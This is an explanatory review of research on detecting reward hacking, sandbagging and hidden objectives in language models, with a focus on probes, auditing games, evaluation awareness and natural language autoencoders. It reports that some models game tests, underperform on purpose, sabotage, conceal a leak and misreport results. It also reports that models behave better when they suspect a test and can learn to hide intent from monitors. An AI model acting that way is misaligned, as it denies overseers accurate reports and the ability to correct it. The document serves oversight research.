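Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B attempted programming problems, and labeled each run by what the agent did. In one setting the agent could edit the tests. In the other it could change only its own program, but it could still game the tests, for example by copying in the expected answers. They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a gamed run a higher score than an honest run on the same problem. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

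A detector that used simple features of the final files did slightly better than one that read activations when the agent could edit the tests (AUC 0.991 against 0.981), but worse when the tests were read-only (0.973 against 0.997). This makes sense because an edited test file is itself evidence, while copied answers can look more like ordinary code. Combining the two detectors gave an AUC of 0.997 overall. An auditor can get most of this performance with black-box access.

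The choice of training labels made a bigger difference. An agent may tamper with one test and still fail another, so its attempt at gaming fails. Where tests were editable, detectors trained only on successful gaming often rated these failed attempts as less suspicious than honest work, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. Detectors trained on all attempts had AUCs of at least 0.95, whether they used files or activations. An auditor who receives a developer's probe should therefore ask what the developer labeled as gaming in the training data.

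A language model produced the labels in this study by reading the final files and test results, and human review agreed with 97% of the 305 labels checked. These labels are better than the ones Wilhelm and colleagues used, but they still can't be used to measure whether activation monitors detect anything that left no trace in the files.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem for math and coding in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. They trained models on prompts that hid the correct answer, which was disguised as a fake problem number in the math problems. To label a response, they swapped the hidden answer for a wrong one. If the model now failed, it had been using the hint, however convincing its reasoning looked, and if it still succeeded, it could solve the problem.

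Their detector uses gradients. For each response, it calculates how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the response's reasoning more likely, then compresses the result into a short list of numbers called a "fingerprint". It sorts the fingerprints into two groups, and a strong language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the gaming. On coding tasks, this method reached an F1 score of around 80%, while a language model reading the reasoning scored about 10%. TRACE, the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cuts the reasoning short at various points and checks whether the model can already give the rewarded answer. It scored about 60%.

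This is the most direct evidence here that access to internals can expose gaming that is not visible in the reasoning, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The model reading the coding agents' reasoning was Qwen2.5-32B, which is weak by the standards of late 2026, and it was not given the inspected examples. The fingerprints also became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were gamed, because the sorting method is biased toward groups of similar size. On the math problems, the fingerprints did better than a classifier that read activations at most stages of training, so an auditor allowed to see activations but not to compute gradients might catch less gaming.

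The swap that produced the labels is also a black-box test, because an auditor who knows where the hint is can change it and see the score drop sharply. Gradients are useful when the auditor doesn't know what the loophole is, which is usually the case.

Research on lying shows most clearly how what a model's text reveals can differ from what its internals reveal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked two such models about the same goal. Both denied having it, but only one was lying, and no reader could tell which from the denial. With the reasoning removed, a probe trained on a large collection of other falsehoods flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for five, just over 0.8 for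 two and 0.63 for one.

Two details weaken this argument for white-box access. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". This check performed about as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908, and it needs only token probabilities, which are grey-box. The researchers had also kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so the result shows that activations contain information missing from the visible answer, but not that this information was missing from the reasoning.

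Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested probes on agents carrying out secret side tasks, which is closer to the work of a coding agent. On Qwen3.5-397B, a far larger model than those in the other probe studies, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only actions. The gap was wider when each detector could flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a strong language model did. However, the agents were following instructions to sabotage and had not learned to game a reward. The language models also couldn't read the agents' reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether probes beat a monitor that can.

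### What happens when training uses the monitor

Developers can penalize whatever a monitor flags during training, but this can make the monitor less reliable. Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure against a reasoning monitor could teach a model to keep gaming the reward while hiding its intent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, reports that both probes and output judges lose reliability when training penalizes what they flag. Its experiments used a single model with 4 billion parameters and no chain of thought.

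The effect isn't inevitable. Jiang and colleagues also used their activation detector as a penalty during training. A strong penalty cut the share of passing solutions that were gamed from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector remained accurate over training runs of 120 to 360 steps. Much of the gaming remained under a weak penalty. When the penalty came from a detector that read only the text of the code, that detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. An activation detector not used in that training still flagged 96% of the gamed solutions.

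Auditors need signals that training has not used. A developer may truthfully report that its monitor finds almost no gaming, but the model may have learned to game in ways the monitor misses. Outsiders can't tell from the model's behavior which monitors influenced its training, so they have to ask for the training records or for staff who can explain them. Training can compromise probes as well as chain-of-thought monitors, so white-box access is less useful if the developer has already trained against the auditor's probe.

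### Rare gaming and false alarms

Most of these experiments involve a lot of gaming, which may be rare in real use. Jiang and colleagues told their agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the tests were read-only and the prompt didn't invite shortcuts, the agent gamed the tests in about 1% of runs.

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent a million times, and the agent games 1% of the tasks. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate then produces:

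- 10,000 gamed runs × 80% = 8,000 true alarms
- 990,000 honest runs × 5% = 49,500 false alarms

Only 8,000 of the 57,500 alarms are correct, or about one in seven, and the monitor misses 2,000 gamed runs.

Reducing false positives helps more than raising recall, because perfect recall would add only 2,000 true alarms. The combined detector of Jiang and colleagues reached 99% recall with a 1% false positive rate on its test set. At those rates, the million runs would yield 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so half of the alarms would be correct.

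The overseer can also send every alarm to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same 80% recall and 5% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 6,400 true alarms and 2,475 false ones would remain, so 72% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This is a practical reason to combine different kinds of signals. Two language models reading the same reasoning are likely to make the same mistakes, while an output monitor and a probe are more likely to make different ones, though somebody has to check that for each model.

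An auditor who wants to know only how common gaming is can tolerate many false alarms. In the original example, the monitor flags 5.75% of all runs. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate and dividing by the difference between recall and false positive rate (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true figure of 1%. But if the false positive rate on real work is 5.5% and the auditor still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to about 1.7%. To avoid that error, the auditor needs a large sample of real runs checked by hand, and those runs are in the developer's records.

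### From small models to deployed ones

Controlled experiments provide their strongest evidence about cause. Because Yan and Hewitt's paired models differed only in their reward, the faulty reward must explain why one gamed the task and the other mostly didn't. The pairs also show that a model's reasoning can fail to mention gaming even when nobody has trained it to hide anything.

They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in the models people use. The faulty rewards in that study contradicted the task on every example, whereas a developer's training presumably mixes many sound tests with some broken ones. The length and judging tasks also required little reasoning. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models found it harder to evade a monitor when they needed written reasoning to complete the task, so an agent repairing a large program might reveal more in its reasoning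 than a model that only has to write too many words.

Model size could matter in the other direction for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes did far worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones, so studies of models with 4 or 8 billion parameters may underestimate what probes can detect from activations.

None of these experiments tested output, reasoning and activation monitors on the same runs and scored them against labels independent of all three. Until someone does that on a large model, the ranking of the three signals rests on comparisons between different models, tasks and definitions of gaming. The researchers also knew which flaw they had planted, an advantage that investigators in blind audits don't have. Determining whether deployed models leave gaming out of their reasoning requires evidence from those models.

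## Blind audits of models with planted flaws

An auditing game recreates the position of an auditor who doesn't know which flaw to look for. A red team trains a model to have some flaw and keeps the details secret. A blue team then has to identify the flaw by a deadline, with a fixed level of access to the model. Because the red team knows the right answer, a referee can mark the blue team's report. If several blue teams examine the same model with different levels of access, their results show fairly directly how much the extra access helped.

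### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), and the flaw they planted was a kind of specification gaming. Developers often score a model's answers during training with a reward model, a second model that predicts, with some errors, how highly people would rate each answer. The red team taught a language model about a list of supposed errors, then trained it to exploit some of them and to keep this aim secret. For example, it recommended bottled water too often. The model also exploited errors on the list that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

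Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts through an interface, did not. The successful teams' methods included applying sparse autoencoders to the model's activations, writing prompts designed to make it reveal its aim, and searching the training data.

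The result favors deeper access, but it can't show which part of that access mattered, because the winners had both internals and records and the losers had neither.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same model to AI agents because they, unlike people, can replay the game without remembering the answer. Each agent could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. It had used this game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

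The data search probably had an unusual advantage because much of the answer was written in the training data, in documents that taught the model about the reward errors. The training records of a coding agent that rewrites tests would contain attempts and scores, but no document explaining that rewriting tests raises the score. An auditor would have to infer that from the scores, as Yan and Hewitt did when they recovered a faulty reward from a small sample of outputs.

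### The sandbagging game

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic published a harder game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team had to find models that were sandbagging, which means performing below their true ability on a test. Sandbagging differs from specification gaming, in which a model scores well on a task it hasn't done, but both produce scores that mislead the overseer.

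The red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless their input contained a kind of password, which the red team could use to prove that the models had the ability they failed to show. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak on only one, a set of cybersecurity puzzles. The other three models, Baobab, Maple and Yew, had no such flaw. The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, so that a blue team would lose if it flagged anything strange.

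In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations, but it couldn't fine-tune the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Yew was the small model that the blue team was using as a trusted comparison, but padded to look larger. The blue team expected more from a large model, so it put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%.

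The probes were more useful than the transcripts. They were trained to detect deception, and their scores were high on many tests for Cedar, more consistently than for any other model. But the harmless habits also set off the probes, and the probes didn't work on Oak at all. Maple triggered a false alarm because the blue team had compared its scores with those from a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger set would have removed the problem. The blue team had white-box access to the activations but couldn't tell which alarms to believe, so it gave the probes little weight.

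In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained every model except Yew, which it had no time for, on a stronger model's correct solution to a single test question, then checked whether the trained model's score on the whole test jumped. Cedar's did, and the blue team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It ended with two correct classifications out of five. Its estimates for Maple, which was honest, and Oak, which wasn't, were both 49%, just below the cutoff, so it got Maple right and Oak wrong.

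The blue team ran out of time before it could try this training on Oak's cybersecurity puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. One demonstration was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models, although the blue team saw this only with Cedar. The same training also raised the science test score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, and recommend that developers use it to remove it.

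The scores are weak evidence of how often such audits would succeed. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the five models would get two or fewer right half the time. Including a practice round, the project covered only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate. The practice round does suggest that much depends on the red team's effort. Its five models were simpler, and the blue team, using only transcripts and prompts, caught one of the two sandbagging models without wrongly flagging any of the honest ones.

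### Flaws that nobody tried to hide

Cedar is a demanding test because the red team set out to make its underperformance look innocent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) instead trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, without training them to evade an audit. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were which reviewed the results.

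The researcher identified all five correctly within two hours, without reading any activations. The transcripts included the models' reasoning, and in one of them a saboteur wrote that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. On its own, the automated tester flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured these warnings. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

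The coding agent that rewrites tests is more like these saboteurs than like Cedar, because nobody trained it to conceal anything. An auditor with grey-box access and enough time to read may therefore do better at catching ordinary specification gaming than the sandbagging game suggests. However, the auditor in this game knew that some of the models might be saboteurs. All three saboteurs also sometimes acted in ways that no honest mistake could explain, while a changed test file is more ambiguous evidence.

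### Why black-box tools often won

Games with human auditors are too small to compare many tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) replaced the blue team with an AI agent to run thousands of audits. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. In one behavior, which closely matches the running example, the model copies expected test answers into its code when a problem is impossible, then presents the result as a complete solution.

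The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
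| The model writes the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| The agent writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated behavior tester | 30.9% |
| Steering of activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the three best tools did no better than ordinary chat, so the variety of the prompts mattered more than the special ways of sending them.

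Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They lowered the rate by three to four points on models with the stronger kind. On the hardest group of models, no tool, black-box or white-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

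Part of the trouble was the investigator agent, Haiku 4.5. On the model that copied test answers, a sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good lead by pointing to features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model was copying answers. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might have followed the lead. Honesty steering caused a different problem by making models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

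In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking with simpler secrets. They trained one model to hint at a secret word, another to follow a coded instruction, and a third to act on knowledge of the user's gender. They also trained all three to deny what they knew. A small language model then had to guess each secret. When it could write the start of the trained model's answer, or have the trained model write the user's next message, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also helped, but less. None of the methods worked well on the secret word when the researchers asked about it directly.

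Cywiński and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the weaker white-box results. A model doesn't need to use its secret to refuse to answer, so the secret may not be present in its activations then. Similarly, an auditor who reads the coding agent's activations during an easy repair may find nothing, because the agent can make the repair without using information about the tests.

Both papers classify their best tools as black-box because they use only text inputs and outputs. But an ordinary chat window doesn't let a user write part of the model's reply or switch off the chat format. An outside auditor would need the developer to enable these options, so they are a form of grey-box access, though one that is easy to provide and exposes no weights.

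In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when white-box tools add information that prompts can't supply. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some of the models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some confidently described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

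They also prove a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the amount of information about the model's decision that the tool's output adds to the input, the earlier answers and the model's explanation. If the explanation already contains everything the tool would show, I is zero and the tool can't help. Deeper access is therefore most valuable for models whose words leave out what drives their decisions. Yan and Hewitt's models, for example, rarely mentioned the gaming in their reasoning.

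Queries can be enough when a model is small. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws, such as a reversed risk factor, in 24 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only request predictions, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems. Of the reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, though most of those described real but small irregularities. An auditor can vary these models' 25 inputs one by one, but can't test every situation a coding agent might meet.

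### How realistic planted flaws are

All of these games depend on the planted flaw resembling one that arises by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models the same quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and matched the models to show each quirk about equally often. The success of white-box tools still varied widely. When the researchers mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how real flaws arise, it was often harder to find in the activations than when they added it afterwards.

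Cywiński and colleagues found the same effect. In an earlier draft, white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret-word model because its training data contained only examples related to the secret. Adding unrelated conversations removed the advantage. The tools' usefulness also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that reason about medical cases, and found that three white-box tools all helped an auditing agent find racial bias, while steering made it worse at finding age bias.

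These artifacts mostly make activations look more informative than they would be in practice, so they can't explain why white-box tools did worse than prompting in *AuditBench*. But planting a flaw could also make activations less informative. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models learned to underperform as a reflex and may have had no clear representation of doing so. A model that works out for itself that its action goes against what the user wants might be easier to detect from its internals.

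Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied unexpected behaviors that models showed without special training, such as a coding mistake caused by misleading parameter names, instead of planting flaws. They edited the prompt and measured whether the behavior changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the result, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

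Most of those behaviors were simpler than gaming a test, and Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can run the model could try the edit. They still advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. For the coding agent, detecting "test file" and "failure" in the activations doesn't show that repeated failure led the agent to edit the tests. Giving the agent a version of the task it can solve and seeing whether it stops editing the tests would be better evidence, and this needs only black-box access.

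### What fine-tuning and training data add

Fine-tuning produced the blue team's only clear success in the sandbagging game, but that test doesn't transfer directly to specification gaming. Training a coding agent on one honest repair might show that it can make honest repairs, but it wouldn't show that the agent has been rewriting tests.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-tuning in a way that fits the problem better. It trains the model on open examples of the suspected behavior and tracks how easily the model learns it. A model that already behaves this way in some situations should need less training to do so everywhere. The method depends on letting only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights change. If too few can change, no model learns anything, and if all of them can, every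 model learns the behavior and the test can't tell them apart.

Their measure compares the limited training with full training:

R = score after training a share p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

The score measures how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts. A high R at a small p suggests that the model already had the habit. For the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a large automated search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both other behaviors.

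Kane and colleagues also trained five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of prompt attack couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but limited fine-tuning distinguished each of the five from its control. It also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models, including the one that copies test answers, from the ordinary model they came from.

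This would suit an auditor who suspects that a coding agent rewrites tests but doesn't know what triggers the behavior. The method requires a guess about the behavior, examples of it (here, rewritten tests), and a comparison with another model or with behaviors that the model is unlikely to have. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. They suggest that developers could offer it by adapting their existing fine-tuning services. The auditor would then need only grey-box access, and the weights would stay with the developer.

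Fine-tuning can also make a model describe its own behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, that leads a model to report what it has learned. On *AuditBench*, agents with this tool outperformed agents with any of the white-box or black-box tools. But when *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the adapter on seven other planted behaviors, it missed some entirely and confidently reported false ones instead.

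Kutsyk and Zieliński built a separate adapter for each model, using the model and its training data. The adapters detected all seven behaviors and made about half as many false reports. Some models' misbehavior had spread well beyond what the training data would predict, so an auditor who read only the data could have missed it. Here an auditor could learn more from records and fine-tuning together than from either alone.

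Developers' records can also provide baselines for interpreting other signals. Taylor and colleagues barred their blue team from identifying the original model behind each suspect. After the game, they compared the two sandbagging models with the original they came from and found that features related to errors and refusals tended to be more prominent in the sandbagging models. A developer normally keeps earlier versions of its own models, and could run an auditor's tools on versions from before and after the suspect training. An auditor with only the final model would have to guess what normal activations look like, which is where the blue team's probes failed.

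## Evidence from production models: test awareness and unspoken reasoning

In an auditing game, the red team knows the right answer, but nobody knows it for a model that a developer is about to release. That model may also recognize the audit and behave differently because of it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs of BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and obtained its answers.

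In that case, evaluation awareness helped the model game a test. Auditors have more reason to worry about a model that games customers' tasks and behaves well in audits. Suppose the coding agent games 20% of hard tasks when it doesn't suspect an audit and 2% when it does. If it recognizes 80% of the auditor's tasks and mistakes 1% of customers' tasks for an audit, the auditor measures a gaming rate of 5.6% and customers see 19.8%. If the two sets of tasks are otherwise alike, the gap is:

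customers' rate − audited rate = (A − D) × (g₀ − g₁)

A is the share of audit runs in which the model suspects an audit (0.80), and D is the same share for customers' runs (0.01). The gaming rate is g₀ without suspicion and g₁ with it. The gap here is A − D times the difference between those two rates, 0.79 × 0.18, or 14.2 percentage points. More audit runs don't shrink the gap. To correct for it, the auditor has to know how often the model suspects an audit and how much that suspicion changes its behavior.

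### How much awareness changes behavior

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how reasoning about a possible test affected the behavior of the reasoning model o3. They edited the model's chain of thought and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing reasoning about a possible test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

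Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of runs in which the model did and did not suspect a test. The effect of insertion was about half as large, perhaps because a pasted remark influences the model less than one it wrote itself. An edit can also affect more than the model's test awareness, because the model then continues from text it would not have produced.

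Apollo Research uses this result to argue for white-box access, but the experiment needs only an unusual form of grey-box access. The auditor must be able to write into the model's reasoning as well as read it, but the developer can keep the weights.

Anyone can run half of this experiment by telling the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with a tempting shortcut and added one sentence to the prompt, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

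The added sentence can only make a model more suspicious. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the unmodified runs, in which case its rate in real use would be higher than 34%. Assuring the model that the task is real might not help, because few real customers would write that.

Across a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. An auditor could easily have seen the lower rate as a success of training. peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest solutions by mistake, then found that Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code. Comparing the report with the code revealed the misreporting without access to internals.

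Steering can reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model hasn't written anything about being tested. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic weakened the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated its behavior audits, its tests of deception and sycophancy, and a biology test. It later did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Apollo Research, some forms of misaligned behavior became more common in both models. These experiments needed white-box access.

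Steering has side effects that make its results harder to interpret. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials it had no permission to use. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature associated with "unsafe and risky code", the model refused to continue. Weakening the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model then did its task by ordinary means. An auditor who had tried only one of these changes would have misunderstood the feature.

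Results may not carry over between models either. In Sonnet 4.5, strengthening the "calm" pattern made the model cheat less often. In an early version of Mythos Preview, strengthening "peaceful" and "relaxed" patterns made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The experiments measured different behavior, so they don't contradict each other, but an auditor can't assume that strengthening a pattern with a reassuring name will make a new model safer.

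### How often models suspect a test

Test awareness is easiest to count when the model's written reasoning includes a suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose reasoning included this during testing. Counting these cases requires grey-box access to the raw chain of thought.

To find cases where Mythos Preview recognized a test without saying so, Anthropic examined transcripts from its automated behavior audits, excluding any whose setup mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It used probes and an "activation verbalizer", a tool that describes activations in words. Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the activations at the start of each of the model's turns, and a grader checked the descriptions for signs of test awareness.

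Neither the tools nor the text showed awareness in 83.0% of turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card, reports that the other 7.6% were turns with awareness only in the activations (6.5%), only in the text (0.8%), or in both (0.3%).

An auditor who read only the text would therefore have found awareness in 1.1% of turns, about one in seven of the cases Anthropic identified. But the activation tools also missed most of the turns in which the model openly wrote about a test, detecting only 0.3 of those 1.1 percentage points, possibly because the verbalizer was applied before the model had written any of the turn. The true rate could be well above 7.6%, and an auditor who has the activations still needs the text.

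About 29% of whole transcripts showed unspoken awareness. If that awareness had made the model behave perfectly in all of these transcripts, and had no such effect in its real work, the true rate of misbehavior would be 1/0.71, or about 1.4 times the audited rate. That would be a modest error for an overall average, but the error could be much larger in the scenarios where Anthropic found awareness most often, including threats of shutdown and agents with wide autonomy in high-stakes settings.

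Newer models score higher on a different measure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

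cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, in direction or in size. This is a serious gap, because 43% tells an auditor something about A in the formula but nothing about g₀ − g₁. Even the direction is uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes cases where the model internally treated a scenario as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway. If it would have held back in a real situation, the audit made it look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

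### Natural language autoencoders

The activation verbalizer is one half of a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers record an activation h from a middle or late layer of the model they are studying.
2. The verbalizer, a specially trained copy of that model, receives h and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
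3. The reconstructor, another copy cut off at the same layer, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description alone, the description must carry much of the same information. The NLAs in the paper recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The error formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on text summaries and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point.

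In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, Anthropic found natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" in runs where the model wrote nothing similar. In another test, NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. CalcSnippets' *Natural Language Autoencoders Are the Kind of Interpretability Breakthrough* identifies this as a test of destructive coding. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a rate for such signs of 26% on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on real user conversations.

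| What researchers did | What they found | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% | Black-box |
| Removed test-aware reasoning from o3 | Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% | Grey-box, with the right to edit reasoning |
| Inserted test-aware reasoning into o3 | Covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6% | Grey-box, with the right to edit reasoning |
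| Compared Mythos Preview's activations with its text | Awareness only in activations in 6.5% of turns, only in text in 0.8% | White-box, plus raw chain of thought |
| Read Claude's activations with an NLA | Unverbalized awareness 16% of the time in one test | White-box, including weights to train the NLA |
| Weakened awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | More of some kinds of misaligned behavior | White-box, with steering |

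None of the internal figures can be checked directly, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed as expected. NLAs indicated test awareness more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic.

The low rate on real conversations suggests that the NLA produces few false positives there, but it may produce more on text that looks like a test. Software benchmarks have a recognizable style, and the NLA could be describing that style when its output mentions an evaluation. The model might represent "this resembles a benchmark" without this affecting its decisions.

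NLA descriptions can also be false. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the passage's theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighboring tokens. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that the descriptions depend on which layer the NLA reads. A single alarming sentence is therefore poor evidence, and an auditor should ask to see the descriptions around it.

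Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's behavior changes to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the NLA indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model by the difference. This worked in about half of their attempts, so the description had captured some, but not all, of what influenced the output.

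In the most convincing check, training data confirmed a lead from the model's activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

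### Internal signs of reward hacking

Anthropic has used the same kinds of tools on episodes of specification gaming. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer anyway. The model then submitted the answer, tried to make it look less suspicious, and did not disclose the leak.

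The model's written reasoning was enough to show that the concealment was deliberate. The activations were more useful for judging the search that came before it. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, but features related to cheating were strongly active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the search was an honest mistake, which the text alone would have left in doubt. That inference depends on having found no worrying features during the search, and one that nobody had identified could have been active.

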